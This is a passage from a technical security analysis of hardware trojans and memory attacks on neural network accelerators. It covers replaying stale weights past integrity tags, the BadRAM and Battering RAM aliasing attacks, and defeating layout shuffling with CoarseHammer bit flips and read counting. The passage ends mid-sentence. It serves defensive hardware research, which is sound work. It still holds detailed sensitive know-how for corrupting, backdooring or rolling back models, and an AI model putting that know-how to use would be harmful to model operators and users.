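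Halts can even give the attacker a particular result, depending on what the system does when the model is unavailable. Suppose a network checks messages for malware, and the mail server delivers them unchecked whenever the network is down. A trojan that halts the accelerator at the right moment gets a malicious message through, just as if it had fooled the network. Premise 5 still holds, because the weights are intact and every tag check has worked. A server that held messages until the network was running again would prevent this, but it would also delay all the legitimate mail.

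## Replay of old data that still passes the check

A trojan that makes blocks fail the integrity check forces a halt, which the operator will notice. The trojan can avoid this by returning a block that the accelerator wrote earlier, along with its original tag. That block isn't corrupt, so the accelerator might accept it even if premise 3 is true and integrity checks catch corruption. To reject the block, the check must also establish that the data is current, a property called freshness.

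### A genuine tag on an old block

A valid tag shows that the key holder once computed it for this data at this address, but not that the data is the latest to be written there. Suppose that a bank's model approves a certain kind of fraudulent payment. The bank fine-tunes the model and loads the corrected weights over the old ones. For the block at address 5000, the tags before and after the update are

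tag_old = *H_K*(*C*_old, 5000, 7)

tag_new = *H_K*(*C*_new, 5000, 8)

where 7 and 8 are the version numbers. The trojan has kept *C*_old and tag_old, and returns them at the next read. The accelerator then recomputes the tag from *C*_old, the address and a version number. The result depends on which number it uses:

| What happens at the update | Number used in the check | Does the old block pass? |
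|---|---|---|
| Same key, number goes up on the chip | 8 | No |
| Same key, number stays the same | 7 | Yes |
| Same key, number goes up but sits unprotected in external memory | 7, returned by the trojan with the old block | Yes |
| New key | Any | No |

Old blocks can also pass the check after a restart if the accelerator resets its counters to zero but keeps its key. The counter values then repeat, so a block from before the restart can match again.

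In counter mode, an unchanged version number also endangers secrecy. The accelerator would encrypt the old and new weights with the same pad, so

*C*_old XOR *C*_new = *P*_old XOR *P*_new.

If the old model is public, anyone who recorded both ciphertexts could calculate the private, fine-tuned weights. *MGX* therefore requires a different number for every write to a given address.

XTS has no version numbers, so an attacker can avoid its scrambling by returning ciphertext that the accelerator wrote earlier to the same address under the same key.

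### Dropping a write instead of storing a copy

A trojan's hidden circuit could store one 512-byte chunk and its 8-byte tag, 520 bytes in total, but not a whole 14-gigabyte model.

The trojan can replay old data without keeping a copy, because the old data is already in memory. When the accelerator writes the corrected block and its new tag, the trojan can discard both writes. Memory doesn't normally confirm that it has stored the data, so the accelerator carries on as if the update had worked. The next read returns the old block with its matching old tag.

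The trojan has to act at the moment of the update and can't recover the new block afterwards. A more elaborate trojan could divert the new block to an unused part of memory and choose between the old and new versions at each read.

The trojan also has to control both the whole block and its tag, because they no longer match if it drops only one of the two writes. A trojan in just one of the eight data chips on a typical server memory module would fail the check, because it could hold back only its own share of the bits, leaving a mixture of old and new. A trojan in the memory controller can control both the block and the tag, as can one in the logic die of an HBM stack if the stack holds both.

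### What old weights could achieve

The simplest use of replay is to undo an update completely. In the bank's case, the old model would keep approving the fraudulent payments. It would otherwise work as well as before, so ordinary accuracy tests might not reveal the rollback. The attacker would need to know only when the update happened and which part of memory it affected, not any of the weights.

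A trojan could also restore only some of the blocks that an update changed. If the update changed *n* blocks, there are 2^*n* possible mixtures, but each block can hold only its old contents or its new ones, so the trojan has far less control than it would by flipping bits in counter mode. For example, the bits that Rakin and colleagues' backdoor needs would appear in the old blocks only by luck. A more realistic aim would be to undo part of an update, such as the last-layer weights for one class, which requires knowing where those weights are.

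None of the experiments cited here measured how a mixture of old and new blocks affects a network. If fine-tuning changed the weights only slightly, the mixture would probably still work and behave somewhere between the two models. If the operator had replaced the model with an unrelated one, the old blocks would act as noise. Their weights would still be of ordinary size, so checking the top exponent bit would not detect them.

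The worst case is replay at an address that once held data supplied by the attacker. Suppose an accelerator uses tags but no version numbers, and reuses memory without changing the key. The attacker submits an image, which the accelerator encrypts, tags and stores. Later, the accelerator writes weights to the same address, and when it reads them back, the trojan returns the old block. The old block's tag is still valid, so the accelerator would accept the attacker's pixels as weights. This would let the attacker choose the values of those weights, even if the accelerator used XTS. The attacker would need some control over where the accelerator puts its data, or a lot of luck.

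### Inference and training

Weights don't change during inference, so a trojan can replay an older version only if the operator has updated the model under the same key. Feature maps are more exposed because the accelerator overwrites them for every input.

If a face-recognition camera at a checkpoint uses an accelerator that doesn't check freshness, a trojan can let in an intruder who follows an employee. The trojan drops every write of one layer's output for the intruder's picture, which leaves the employee's feature map in memory. In a simple network where each layer feeds only the next, the remaining layers then compute the employee's result again and the gate opens. The attacker can get a chosen answer this way without knowing the weights, but the trojan has to act at the right moment.

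Training and fine-tuning rewrite the weights constantly. At each step, the accelerator computes

*w*_new = *w* − *α* × *g*,

where *g* is the gradient and *α* sets the size of the step. A run of 100,000 steps therefore produces 100,000 versions of every block that it trains.

A trojan that always drops the writes to one block freezes that block's weights at their starting values. The accelerator calculates gradients from the weights it reads, so the rest of the network would adapt to the frozen ones. Developers often freeze parts of a network deliberately, which suggests the damage could be small and hard to notice. Freezing every block would be obvious because the error would stop falling.

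An attacker might do better to let training run normally and return old blocks only when the operator copies out the finished model. The training records would look fine, but the saved copy would lack some of what the model had learned. To detect this, the operator would have to test the saved copy on the behaviour the training was meant to change.

### A hash tree with its root on the chip

Processors can prevent replay with a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree. The version numbers stay in external memory, and the processor protects them as follows:

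1. It divides the version numbers into groups of eight and computes a hash of each group.
2. It divides those hashes into groups of eight and hashes them again, and repeats this until only one hash is left.
3. It keeps the last hash, called the root, on the chip.

Every write changes a version number, all the hashes above it and the root. On a read, the processor checks the hashes from the block's version number up to the root. A trojan can return an old block with its old tag, version number and hashes, but it can't replace the root, which matches only the current contents of memory.

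Checking the tree requires many extra memory reads. A memory of 16 gigabytes has 268 million blocks of 64 bytes, so grouping them by eight gives ten levels of hashes. Processors shorten most checks by keeping recently verified entries on the chip. According to *MGX*, the 56-bit version numbers in the original SGX also add 11 percent to storage and memory traffic.

*GuardNN* simulated an Intel design of this type on a neural network accelerator. The design increased memory accesses by 35.3 percent for inference and 37.8 percent for training. *GuardNN*'s own scheme, which has tags but no tree, increased them by 2.4 percent for inference and 2.3 percent for training.

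### Version numbers from on-chip counters

An accelerator that generates its version numbers on the chip doesn't need the tree. *MGX* does this with two registers. The first counts models loaded or, during training, updates to the weights, and its value is the version number for all the weights. The second counts inputs. A feature map's version number combines this input count with the number of the layer that produced the map.

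If the layer number takes 8 bits of a 64-bit version number, 56 bits remain for the input count. An accelerator that processed a million inputs per second would take more than 2,000 years to overflow the count.

When the bank loads the corrected model, the count rises to 8, and the accelerator checks every weight block against that number. The old blocks fail the check, whether the trojan stored copies of them or dropped the writes that would have replaced them. At the checkpoint, the intruder's picture has a new input number, so the employee's old feature map fails too.

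*MGX* assumes that training updates all the weights the same number of times, but fine-tuning often changes only some of them. The unchanged weights keep tags with older version numbers. The accelerator could rewrite those weights under the new number or keep a separate counter for them, but it must not simply accept older numbers, because that would allow replay again.

Weights and feature maps use different formulas, which could occasionally produce the same version number. This would matter only if both occupied the same address at different times under one key. Adding a bit to the version number to mark the data type would prevent these collisions.

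Version numbers don't help if someone loads last year's model file, because the accelerator will store the old weights under a new version number with valid tags. In *GuardNN*, only the signed hash of the weights would reveal that they were old.

### The counter that GuardNN takes from the host

In *GuardNN*, starting a session creates a new memory key and resets all the counters, so blocks from earlier sessions no longer pass the check. The on-chip weight counter then goes up by one with each import of weights.

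For feature maps, the accelerator counts the writes itself, but for reads it relies on the host, the ordinary processor that schedules its work. The host uses an instruction called SetReadCTR to specify which count applies to a range of addresses. The accelerator then doesn't have to track which layer wrote each piece of data, and software can rearrange the work to run faster. *GuardNN* points out that a wrong count can't reveal secret data, since it affects only decryption, but it could undermine integrity.

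Suppose layers 1, 3 and 5 write their outputs to memory area A, and layers 2 and 4 write theirs to area B. Layer 6 should read layer 5's output from area A, using a count of 5. A malicious host sets the count to 3 instead, and a trojan drops layer 5's writes, so layer 3's output and tags remain in area A. The tags match, so the check passes and layer 6 processes layer 3's output as if layers 4 and 5 didn't exist.

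This attack needs both the host and the trojan. The trojan can return old data with its old tag, but the tag passes only if the host supplies the old count. If the host supplies the old count and the trojan does nothing, the current tag fails. The old data probably also has to come from the same input, because the version number for a write includes the accelerator's own input count. If the read check didn't include that count, the host and trojan could bring back a feature map from another person's input.

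The user can detect the wrong value from a signed record. With the integrity option on, the accelerator hashes every instruction it executes along with the instruction's operands, including the 3 in SetReadCTR. It then signs this hash together with the hashes of the input, weights and output. The user calculates the expected instruction hash from the correct sequence, which has a 5 in place of the 3, and sees that the two hashes differ. The host can't forge the signature because the private key never leaves the accelerator.

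The record doesn't stop the accelerator from producing the wrong answer, so it helps only users who check it before relying on the output. Signing also took 4.8 milliseconds on the prototype, longer than the average of 2.9 milliseconds that the fastest configuration needed to process an image with the AlexNet classifier. An operator might therefore skip signatures in a system that has to react quickly.

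Still, the read counter gives a malicious host little new power, because the host already chooses the instructions and could leave out layers 4 and 5. The signed record would expose that omission too.

### BadRAM and Battering RAM

Attacks on server processors show that replay is practical when memory encryption doesn't guarantee that data is current, a property called freshness. *BadRAM* (De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues, 2025) compares five processor schemes, of which only the original version of Intel's SGX guarantees freshness. Intel's TDX detects altered data but not old data, while AMD's SEV-SNP, Arm's CCA and the server version of SGX guarantee neither integrity nor freshness.

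BadRAM, which became public in December 2024, targets SEV-SNP, a feature that protects virtual machines from whoever runs the server. Each memory module has a small chip, the SPD, that reports the module's size when the server starts. The attacker changes the data on this chip so that the module appears larger than it is. The processor then uses extra addresses, which the module maps to memory that already has another address. Two addresses for the same memory are called aliases. Through an alias, an attacker who controls the server's software can copy encrypted data that the processor would normally block access to, and put it back later.

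The equipment costs about $10. Tom's Hardware's *BadRAM attack breaches AMD secure VMs using a Raspberry Pi Pico* lists it as a Raspberry Pi Pico (a tiny computer), a memory socket and a 9-volt battery. The attacker needs physical access to the module only once, or not at all if the manufacturer left the SPD chip unlocked. De Meulemeester and colleagues used the aliases to break SEV-SNP's attestation, the signed report showing a customer which software their virtual machine started with. An attacker could put a backdoor in the virtual machine and still present a report that looked genuine.

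AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* rates the flaw as medium severity, 5.3 on a ten-point scale. AMD released firmware that checks for memory aliases on two generations of its EPYC server processors, and the attestation report now shows whether the memory passed that check. AMD also recommends memory modules with a locked SPD chip.

Intel's TDX and server SGX already had a similar check at startup. *Supporting Intel(r) SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (2025) describes a further safeguard that uses one of the error-correction bits to mark memory that SGX has written. If SGX reads a block without the mark, the system treats this as an attack and disables SGX. This prevents ordinary software from inserting data into protected memory, but an old block written by SGX would still carry the mark, so replaying it would pass this check.

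A check at startup can't detect aliases created later. De Meulemeester and colleagues raised this possibility in their BadRAM presentation, and several of them exploited it in a second attack, Battering RAM, made public in 2025. They built an interposer for DDR4 memory that behaves normally while the server starts and creates aliases once the server is running. The interposer costs less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, where some of the researchers work. Van Bulck, one of the researchers, lists server SGX and SEV-SNP as broken by the attack.

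On server SGX, the attack gave arbitrary read and write access to protected memory, partly because SGX uses one key for all the programs it protects. Ciphertext captured from a victim's program therefore decrypts correctly for an attacker's program that later occupies the same address.

Neither company plans to fix the problem on existing processors. AMD says in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) that the attack falls outside SEV-SNP's threat model. Intel also treats such attacks as out of scope, but suggests turning on the integrity mode in some newer Xeon processors as additional protection against aliases. Tags without version numbers would still miss an old block returned to its own address under the same key.

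### How far this applies to accelerators

An accelerator would have the same basic weakness if its memory encryption doesn't check that data is current. A trojan in the memory controller could redirect memory accesses to replay old data, as the Battering RAM interposer does, without anyone having to open the server. It could also stay inactive during startup, so a check for memory aliases at that point wouldn't find it.

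The specific methods depend more on the hardware. HBM sits inside the GPU's package, so it has no module with an SPD chip that an attacker could rewrite and no exposed bus for an interposer. De Meulemeester and colleagues list highly integrated memory as one of two principled countermeasures, though it doesn't protect against a trojan built into the memory itself. DDR or GDDR memory on an accelerator's circuit board is easier to reach, but the faster signals of newer memory make an interposer harder to build. *TEE.fail* describes one that works on DDR5.

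The processor attacks also relied on control of the server's operating system or hypervisor, which a trojan may not have. That control let the attackers decide where the victim's data went and when to replay it, while a trojan working alone has to find its targets from the memory traffic. The attackers could also gain a lot by replaying a few bytes, such as the hash in an attestation report, but replaying a few bytes of weights will usually achieve much less.

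The other countermeasure De Meulemeester and colleagues list is strong cryptography, which they say Intel, AMD and Arm have all abandoned. Ensuring freshness adds much less overhead in an accelerator that follows *MGX*, which adds only two registers to a design that already has tags.

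## Whether a randomized layout hides chosen weights

Premise 4 is that a shuffled layout hides where any chosen weight lies. This can hold against an attacker who knows where software normally puts each weight but not the shuffle, provided that the accelerator shuffles small pieces under a secret key and the trojan can't reach the circuit that does the shuffling. The attacker then has almost no chance of changing one particular weight on purpose. A shuffle does much less to stop someone who only wants to ruin the network, because many different weights would work as targets.

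### Who knows the map

Operating systems already randomize addresses when they start a program, a measure called address space layout randomization (ASLR). According to *Software-based Microarchitectural Attacks* (2017), all modern operating systems use a coarse form, which randomizes only where each region of memory begins. A finer form also shuffles functions and variables within a region. *Oreo* (2024) explains that the coarse form moves everything in a region by the same secret offset. One leaked address therefore reveals all the others in that region, as *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) points out.

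ASLR is poorly suited to stopping a memory trojan because it randomizes the virtual addresses that programs use, which the processor translates into physical addresses before a request reaches the memory. The operating system decides which physical page holds which data. That choice varies from run to run, but nothing makes it secret or hard to influence.

Memory hardware also rearranges addresses. DRAM chips often XOR some bits of a row number with others before opening a row. But the chip uses the same function in every bank (a separately operated section of the memory), and *Preventing Rowhammer Exploits via Low-Cost Domain-Aware Memory Allocation* (2024) concludes that each row's position can still be identified. NVIDIA doesn't reveal how its GPUs map addresses to DRAM rows, even to privileged software. For *GPUHammer*, Lin and colleagues recovered what they needed of the mapping by timing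 pairs of accesses, since two accesses to different rows of the same bank take longer. They found that the mapping is typically stable for large allocations, such as those a model needs. An attacker who supplied the memory controller wouldn't need to time accesses, because the controller does the mapping.

A secret layout needs a random key. *Randomized Line-to-Row Mapping for Low-Overhead Rowhammer Mitigations* (Saxena, Mathur and Qureshi, 2023) describes Rubix, a design that uses one. In the static version, the memory controller encrypts the number of each 64-byte block with a small cipher, using a 96-bit key that the system picks at random at startup. The dynamic version XORs row numbers with random keys and gradually swaps the data into a new layout while the system runs.

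| Method | Who knows the map | What it moves | When the map changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse ASLR | Operating system | Whole regions of virtual memory | When a program starts |
| Built-in DRAM scrambling | Anyone who works it out | DRAM rows | Never |
| Rubix, static | Memory controller | 64 to 256 bytes | At restart |
| Rubix, dynamic | Memory controller | 64 to 256 bytes | Gradually, during use |

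Rubix comes closest to the keyed permutation that premise 4 needs, but Saxena and colleagues designed it to reduce the overhead of Rowhammer defences by spreading busy blocks over many rows. They acknowledge that timing attacks can reveal which blocks share a row. Their cipher also sits in the memory controller, so a trojan in the memory die would receive only shuffled addresses, but one in the controller could read each address before and after the shuffle. Like the encryption engine, the shuffling circuit should come before any part the designer doesn't trust on the path from the compute units to memory.

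The dynamic version has a further weakness if the aim is secrecy. Suppose that a block normally belongs in row *L* and the attacker discovers that it is in row *L'*. Then

key = *L* XOR *L'*,

and the same key locates every other block in its group, until the key changes. A group contains blocks from every row in memory. With the static version's cipher, one known position shouldn't reveal any others.

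### The odds of a blind guess

A model with 70 billion bf16 weights takes up 140 gigabytes, or about 2.2 billion blocks of 64 bytes. If the accelerator shuffles these blocks perfectly and its read order doesn't reveal their positions, a trojan that guesses the location of one chosen block has about a 1 in 2.2 billion chance of being right.

The odds change when more than one block would serve. If *K* of the *N* blocks are good enough, the chance of hitting at least one of them in *q* independent guesses is

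1 − (1 − *K*/*N*)^*q*.

If 1,000 blocks are suitable, each guess has a 1 in 2.2 million chance of hitting one. If 1 percent of the blocks are suitable, the chance is 1 in 100, and 300 guesses have a 95 percent chance of hitting at least one. A trojan on the data path could make 300 guesses in a fraction of a second.

An attacker who wants to ruin a network can often choose among many targets. In *DeepHammer*, Yao and colleagues found that about 1 percent of single-bit flips in quantized weights caused an observable loss of accuracy. Their search could also find many different sets of bits to flip, each enough to wreck the same model.

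By contrast, planting a backdoor requires changing several particular weights at once. The trojan that Warnecke and colleagues built replaced 30 weights. If those were in 30 different blocks of the 70-billion-weight model, an attacker guessing all their locations blindly would succeed about once in 10^280 tries.

The size of the shuffled pieces matters as much as the number of suitable targets. For the next table, we assume that an accomplice can query the model and test one position per second.

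| Size of each shuffled piece | Number of pieces | Time to try every position |
|---|---|---|
| 64 bytes | 2.2 billion | 69 years |
| 256 bytes | 547 million | 17 years |
| 4-kilobyte page | 34 million | 13 months |
| 2-megabyte page | 67,000 | 19 hours |

These times are optimistic for the attacker, who would have to work out from the network's outputs which weights each test had altered. Still, shuffling 2-megabyte pages offers little security. The shuffle also preserves the order within each page, so a trojan that finds the right page can locate every weight in it.

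The trojan could skip the search and flip the same bit position in all 67,000 pages. One flip would hit the intended weight, but the other 66,999 would hit unintended ones. That many flips would probably ruin the model, so this shortcut suits sabotage better than a backdoor.

Counting all possible layouts makes a coarse shuffle look stronger than it is. A matrix with 4,096 rows has 4,096! possible row orders, a number with about 13,000 digits. But an attacker who wants one row needs only that row's position, and has a 1 in 4,096 chance of guessing it. *A Survey on Security Metrics* makes the related point that for ASLR, entropy, the usual measure of how random a layout is, only indirectly reflects how much harder an attack becomes.

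Designers have a reason to shuffle memory in larger pieces, because DRAM opens a whole row at a time and further reads from an open row are fast. In simulations by Saxena and colleagues, 55 percent of accesses found their row already open under a standard Intel layout. This fell to about zero when the controller shuffled single blocks, and to 31 percent when it shuffled groups of four. The memory used 10.6 percent more power with single blocks and 4.3 percent more with groups of four. The simulations ran ordinary processor workloads. An accelerator reads weights in long sequential runs, so shuffling may reduce its efficiency more.

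### Changing the map while the model runs

Frequently changing the layout does little to stop an attacker who is blindly guessing the location of one block. With a fixed layout of *N* possible positions, the attacker can rule out each failed position and needs about *N*/2 tries on average. If the layout changes after every try, the average doubles to *N*.

Changing the layout repeatedly helps much more when the attacker needs several blocks. An attacker can find the blocks in a fixed layout one at a time, perhaps over months, but if the layout keeps changing, earlier discoveries become useless and the attacker has to hit all the blocks at once.

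Moving data hides it only if the accelerator re-encrypts it each time. Otherwise, a trojan can track an encrypted block by storing its first 8 bytes and searching for them elsewhere. The chance that any of the other 2.2 billion blocks starts with the same 8 bytes is about 1 in 8 billion. Rubix's dynamic version moves blocks without re-encrypting them, so it would need this extra step.

In counter mode, each move also needs a new version number, because two swapped blocks would otherwise reuse each other's pads.

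### DNN-Defender: moving the rows that matter

Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues (2023), in *DNN-Defender*, use relocation to protect quantized networks from Rowhammer. They first run an attacker's own search on a copy of the model to find its most damaging bits, then repeat the search several times, each time skipping the bits already found. The DRAM rows that hold these bits become the target rows. The memory controller protects each one in four steps, using a DRAM operation that copies a row without sending it over the bus:

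1. It copies a randomly chosen row into a reserved row.
2. It copies the target row to the random row's place.
3. It copies the random row from the reserved row to the target row's old place.
4. It copies a less important neighbouring row into the reserved row, and can use that row as the random row in the next swap.

A swap takes 270 nanoseconds, and the controller has to complete it before an attacker can access the adjacent rows enough times to flip a bit. In one recent type of memory, flipping a bit takes about 4,800 accesses.

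Zhou and colleagues tested DNN-Defender in simulation. Flipping 20 chosen bits reduced the accuracy of an unprotected ResNet-20 image classifier from 91.71 to 10.90 percent. With DNN-Defender protecting the bits, accuracy stayed at 91.71 percent after 1,150 attempted flips. With two earlier defences that move the hammered row instead of the row under attack, accuracy fell to about 76 percent after fewer than 400 flips. On memory whose bits flip after 4,000 accesses, an attacker using Rowhammer would need about 1,180 days to succeed within the simulated limits.

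However, the result provides almost no evidence about whether swapping rows hides the weights, because Zhou and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the DRAM layout and can track a target row to its new place. The defence works because copying a row restores the charge in its cells, so the attacker has to start hammering again. A trojan on the data path doesn't depend on charge leaking away, so it can alter a weight immediately after a swap.

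A trojan in the memory die could also follow the swaps easily, because the die does the copying. The frequent swaps could even help the attacker, because the controller deliberately moves the most damaging rows, which distinguishes them from the rest.

### ObfusBFA: padding the model with dummies

*ObfusBFA* (Yan, Qiu and Zhang, 2025) changes the layout in software by adding parts to the network that don't affect its output. These include dummy layers, which multiply their input by the identity matrix and so pass it on unchanged, and dummy neurons, whose weights are all zero. The additions move the real weights to different positions in memory.

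The software always inserts dummies near the weights that a gradient search ranks as most vulnerable, and inserts them elsewhere with a chosen probability. It then repeats the search on the padded model and accepts the new layout only if no vulnerable weight is at an address that held one before. The layout changes each time the model is loaded, and the operator can also change it during use, for example every 10 minutes. The attacker may know the original model and the method, but not the random numbers or the padded model.

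| Attack and network | Flips | Result without defence | Result with ObfusBFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce accuracy, ResNet-50 (normally 75.84%) | 10 | 0.10% accuracy | 75.85% accuracy |
| Reduce accuracy, ResNet-20 (normally 85.36%) | 30 | 11.46% accuracy | 82.53% accuracy |
| Targeted Bit Trojan, ResNet-50 | 131 | 100% success | 0% success |
| Targeted Bit Trojan, ResNet-20 | 97 | 93.99% success | 2.22% success |

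The backdoor results are the best evidence here for premise 4. A hardware trojan could reuse the Targeted Bit Trojan's list of bit flips, but the attack almost completely failed once its targets had moved. Across three targeted attacks and five networks, the highest success rate after the defence was 21.4 percent. The defence increased running time by 6.6 percent in a comparison on ResNet-20.

Yan and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the defence and flips a range of bits around each original position, up to 11 on either side. They report no significant drop in accuracy, though ResNet-20 fell to 76 percent in one setting. This attacker was also quite weak. If the padding can shift a layer by thousands of positions, searching 11 on either side will nearly always miss. A trojan could try many more positions, and its chance of success would depend on how many different shifts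 the padding allows. Weights between two insertions may also move together, so finding one could reveal where its neighbours are, as with coarse ASLR.

The 10-minute interval relies on Rowhammer being slow. A Rowhammer attacker may need anywhere from dozens of seconds to hours to flip the right bits, whereas a trojan needs one read. The interval would have to be shorter than the time a trojan takes to learn the new layout, which nobody appears to have measured. The trojan would also observe the padded model as it passes through the circuit, which Yan and colleagues' attacker cannot do, so the padding hides little unless the accelerator also encrypts the weights.

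### CoarseHammer: any bit in the right place

Both defences try to turn chosen bit flips into random ones, on the assumption that random flips do little harm. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) presents a Rowhammer attack, CoarseHammer, that gets around this. The attack needs no weight values, gradients or test data, only the network's architecture, which an attacker can often work out by other means.

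The attack's targets are the few small tensors (arrays of numbers) that an int8 network usually keeps at higher precision. In image classifiers these include the biases, which are constants that the network adds to each channel's output. In language models they include the normalization weights, which rescale the values passing between layers. A 32-bit bias with scale *s* changes by

± *s* × 2^*k*

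when bit *k* flips. The network adds the bias to every output of its channel, so a flip in a high bit can push the whole channel to its limit on every input. Across six image and audio classifiers, a flip in a typical bias tensor changed the network's raw output scores 65 to 12,000 times as much as one in a typical int8 tensor, measured by the expected squared change.

CoarseHammer can therefore use a flip in any bit of these tensors. Abumandour and colleagues first tested it by simulating flips in randomly sampled bits of the tensors. They counted a run as successful if accuracy fell to chance, the accuracy from always giving the most common answer.

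| | Six small classifiers | Four language models |
|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | 22,600 to 23.5 million | 1.5 to 3.8 billion |
| Maximum flips per run | 32 | 64 |
| Lowest success rate for any model | 89.8% | 81.5% |
| Median flips in successful runs, hardest model | 14 | 24 |

On four of the classifiers, the median successful run needed two to four flips. Spreading up to 64 flips over all the parameters instead had little effect on five of the six classifiers in the median run, and the language models fell to chance in at most 12.5 percent of runs. This approximates an attack on perfectly shuffled memory by someone who can make only 64 flips.

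Accepting any bit also makes Rowhammer much easier. Suppose that the attacker has searched *m* memory pages for weak cells, and that each cell is weak with probability *p*. The chance of being able to flip *r* particular bits, each in its own page, is about

(*mp*/*r*)^*r*

when *mp*/*r* is small. For 1 gigabyte of memory with one weak cell in 100 million, this gives 0.26 percent for one bit and about 2 × 10^-113 for 28 bits. The chance of flipping at least one bit somewhere in the classifiers' high-precision tensors is 94.8 percent or more. On simulated memory of this quality, CoarseHammer reduced networks to chance in up to 84 percent of runs, while three attacks that need particular bits never did.

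Continued training doesn't protect the network, because it changes the values but not which tensors have high precision. The researchers flipped up to four bits per epoch (one pass through the training data) while six classifiers trained for 50 epochs. Accuracy fell to chance in every run on four of the classifiers, in 92 percent of runs on ResNet-18, and in 44 percent on ResNet-50. Capping each layer's outputs at the largest values seen in normal use didn't lower the attack's success rate on any classifier, because int8 arithmetic already imposes nearly the same caps.

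### How it got past address randomization

Abumandour and colleagues then ran the full attack on a real Intel computer with ASLR turned on and Rowhammer protection in its memory. Instead of looking for the tensors, they arranged for the operating system to put them on weak memory cells:

1. The attacker searches its own memory for pages with weak cells.
2. It loads a dummy model with the victim's architecture and random weights. The loading software allocates memory in an order set by the sizes and types of the tensors, so the dummy shows at what points in the loading process the target tensors receive their pages.
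3. It frees the weak pages just before the victim reaches those points. Linux reuses the most recently freed pages first, so the victim receives them.
4. It hammers the rows next to every weak page.

Over 40 test loads, ASLR spread the pages holding ResNet-18's biases across 79 different positions in the queue of freed pages, all within a span of 262 positions. The attacker put weak pages in the positions where the targets appeared most often and harmless pages in the others, without needing to know which weak page held which tensor.

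With 16 weak pages, the median attack reduced all four language models to 25 percent on MMLU, which is chance for four-option questions. ResNet-50 fell from 96.1 to 21.6 percent, and the four other classifiers in this test ended at or near chance. On average, 64 to 67 flips landed in each language model, and none of these models crashed.

CoarseHammer only destroys accuracy, so it doesn't show that an attacker can make a model behave in a chosen way despite a randomized layout. The computer's memory was also unencrypted, but encryption without integrity tags would probably not have helped. With counter mode, each bit flip in the encrypted data would flip the same bit after decryption. With XTS, each flip would scramble a block of four 32-bit biases.

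Abumandour and colleagues argue that defences such as ObfusBFA can't stop their attack, because it doesn't depend on exact positions. They didn't test this, and dummy neurons would change the tensor sizes that the attacker uses to predict page allocation. The argument is strongest for defences that only reorder the contents of each tensor, since the order of the biases doesn't matter if the attack can use any of them.

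A shuffle that mixes the sensitive tensors with everything else would help more, but mainly by raising the number of flips needed. In the language models, these tensors hold less than 0.04 percent of the bits. To land 24 flips in them blindly, an attacker would have to make at least 60,000 flips in total, far more than the few hundred that landed in the largest CoarseHammer tests. A trojan on the data path of a model with 1.5 billion int8 weights would have to alter about one 64-byte block in 400 during a single pass. Hiding the order of reads would also require ORAM, which Jin and colleagues consider unrealistic for accelerators and which wouldn't prevent blind flips.

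A simpler remedy is to keep the sensitive tensors on the chip, where a memory trojan can't reach them once the accelerator has loaded and verified them. These tensors take up less than about 1.3 megabytes in an 8-bit model with 3.2 billion weights. This doesn't work for a model stored entirely in bf16, because flipping the top exponent bit of nearly any weight can then do the same damage.

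## What memory access patterns still reveal

A shuffled layout hides where the accelerator stores each weight, but not when the accelerator reads it. Most accelerators read their weights in a fixed order, so a trojan can find a chosen weight by counting reads, regardless of its address. Premise 4 therefore fails against a trojan that can see all the traffic. Encryption doesn't hide these reads, because the memory can't serve a request without its type and address.

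### Counting reads

Lee and colleagues note that neural network accelerators generally move data in a regular, predetermined way, without the conditional branches found in ordinary programs. Suppose a layer has a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of bf16 weights, and the accelerator reads it row by row in blocks of 64 bytes. Each block holds 32 weights and each row fills 128 blocks, so the thousandth read of that layer always returns weights 3,297 to 3,328 of the eighth row. Shuffling moves this block to another address, but the accelerator has to undo the shuffle to compute correctly, so its thousandth read still fetches the same block.

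Encryption stops a trojan from recognizing a weight by its value, and shuffling stops it from using the usual address. Counting gets around both. What the attacker gains depends on the rest of the protection:

- In counter mode without tags, the trojan can XOR a mask into the thousandth block and give a known weight any value.
- In XTS mode without tags, it can scramble any 16-byte unit the attacker chooses.
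- If the accelerator checks a tag on every read, it rejects the block, so counting only lets the attacker choose when the halt happens.

The circuit would be simple. A 32-bit counter can count to 4.3 billion, about twice the number of 64-byte blocks in a model with 70 billion bf16 weights. Each flip on the attacker's list needs a 32-bit count and 9 bits for the position within the block, so the list would be about as large as a list of addresses.

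The attacker also has to know the reading order, which depends on the model's structure and on how the software divides each layer into pieces. For a public model, the attacker could run the same software on an identical accelerator and record the requests. A software update that changed the order would make the counts useless.

Watching memory requests is practical on ordinary processors. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2019), in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, extracted detailed access patterns from a protected program by observing the unencrypted address bus. Caching made this harder, because a request reaches the bus only if the data isn't already in the processor's cache. This is less of an obstacle with large models, whose weights cross the bus on every pass.

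Counting is less exact on a GPU, where many cores request data in parallel and the order of requests may vary slightly each time. If the target block could arrive up to 50 places early or late, with every place equally likely, a trojan that altered one block would hit the target about once in 100 tries. That is still far better than the 1 in 2.2 billion chance of a blind guess.

The shuffle gives more protection if the trojan is in only part of the memory. Suppose an accelerator scatters its blocks at random over eight memory stacks, one of which contains the trojan. When the trojan has counted a million requests, the accelerator has made about 8 million, give or take 7,500, so the attacker knows only roughly which weight is passing. A trojan in the memory controller doesn't have this problem, because it handles every request.

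### Upsetting the count

The accelerator could read each layer's blocks in a new random order on every pass. A layer mostly adds up products, and reordering them changes the sum only by small rounding differences. In the example above, the thousandth read could then be any of the layer's 524,288 blocks.

Reading blocks in random order works only if the layout is also secret, because with the standard layout the trojan could still find weights by address. Even with both measures, the trojan can still identify which blocks belong to which layer, and the accelerator loses some of the speed it gains from reading neighbouring blocks together.

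Dummy reads, which fetch data that the accelerator doesn't need, are a poor alternative. If the accelerator makes a dummy read before half of its real reads, chosen at random, the thousandth real read comes at about position 1,500. The standard deviation is

√(1,000 × ½ × ½) ≈ 16.

The accelerator makes 50 percent more reads, but the trojan can still locate the target to within a few dozen positions. The uncertainty grows with the square root of the number of real reads, so the position of the millionth real read would have a standard deviation of only 500.

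### Finding the start of a layer

A counter needs a starting point, and the trojan that Zhao and colleagues designed already has a way to find one. It works in two steps:

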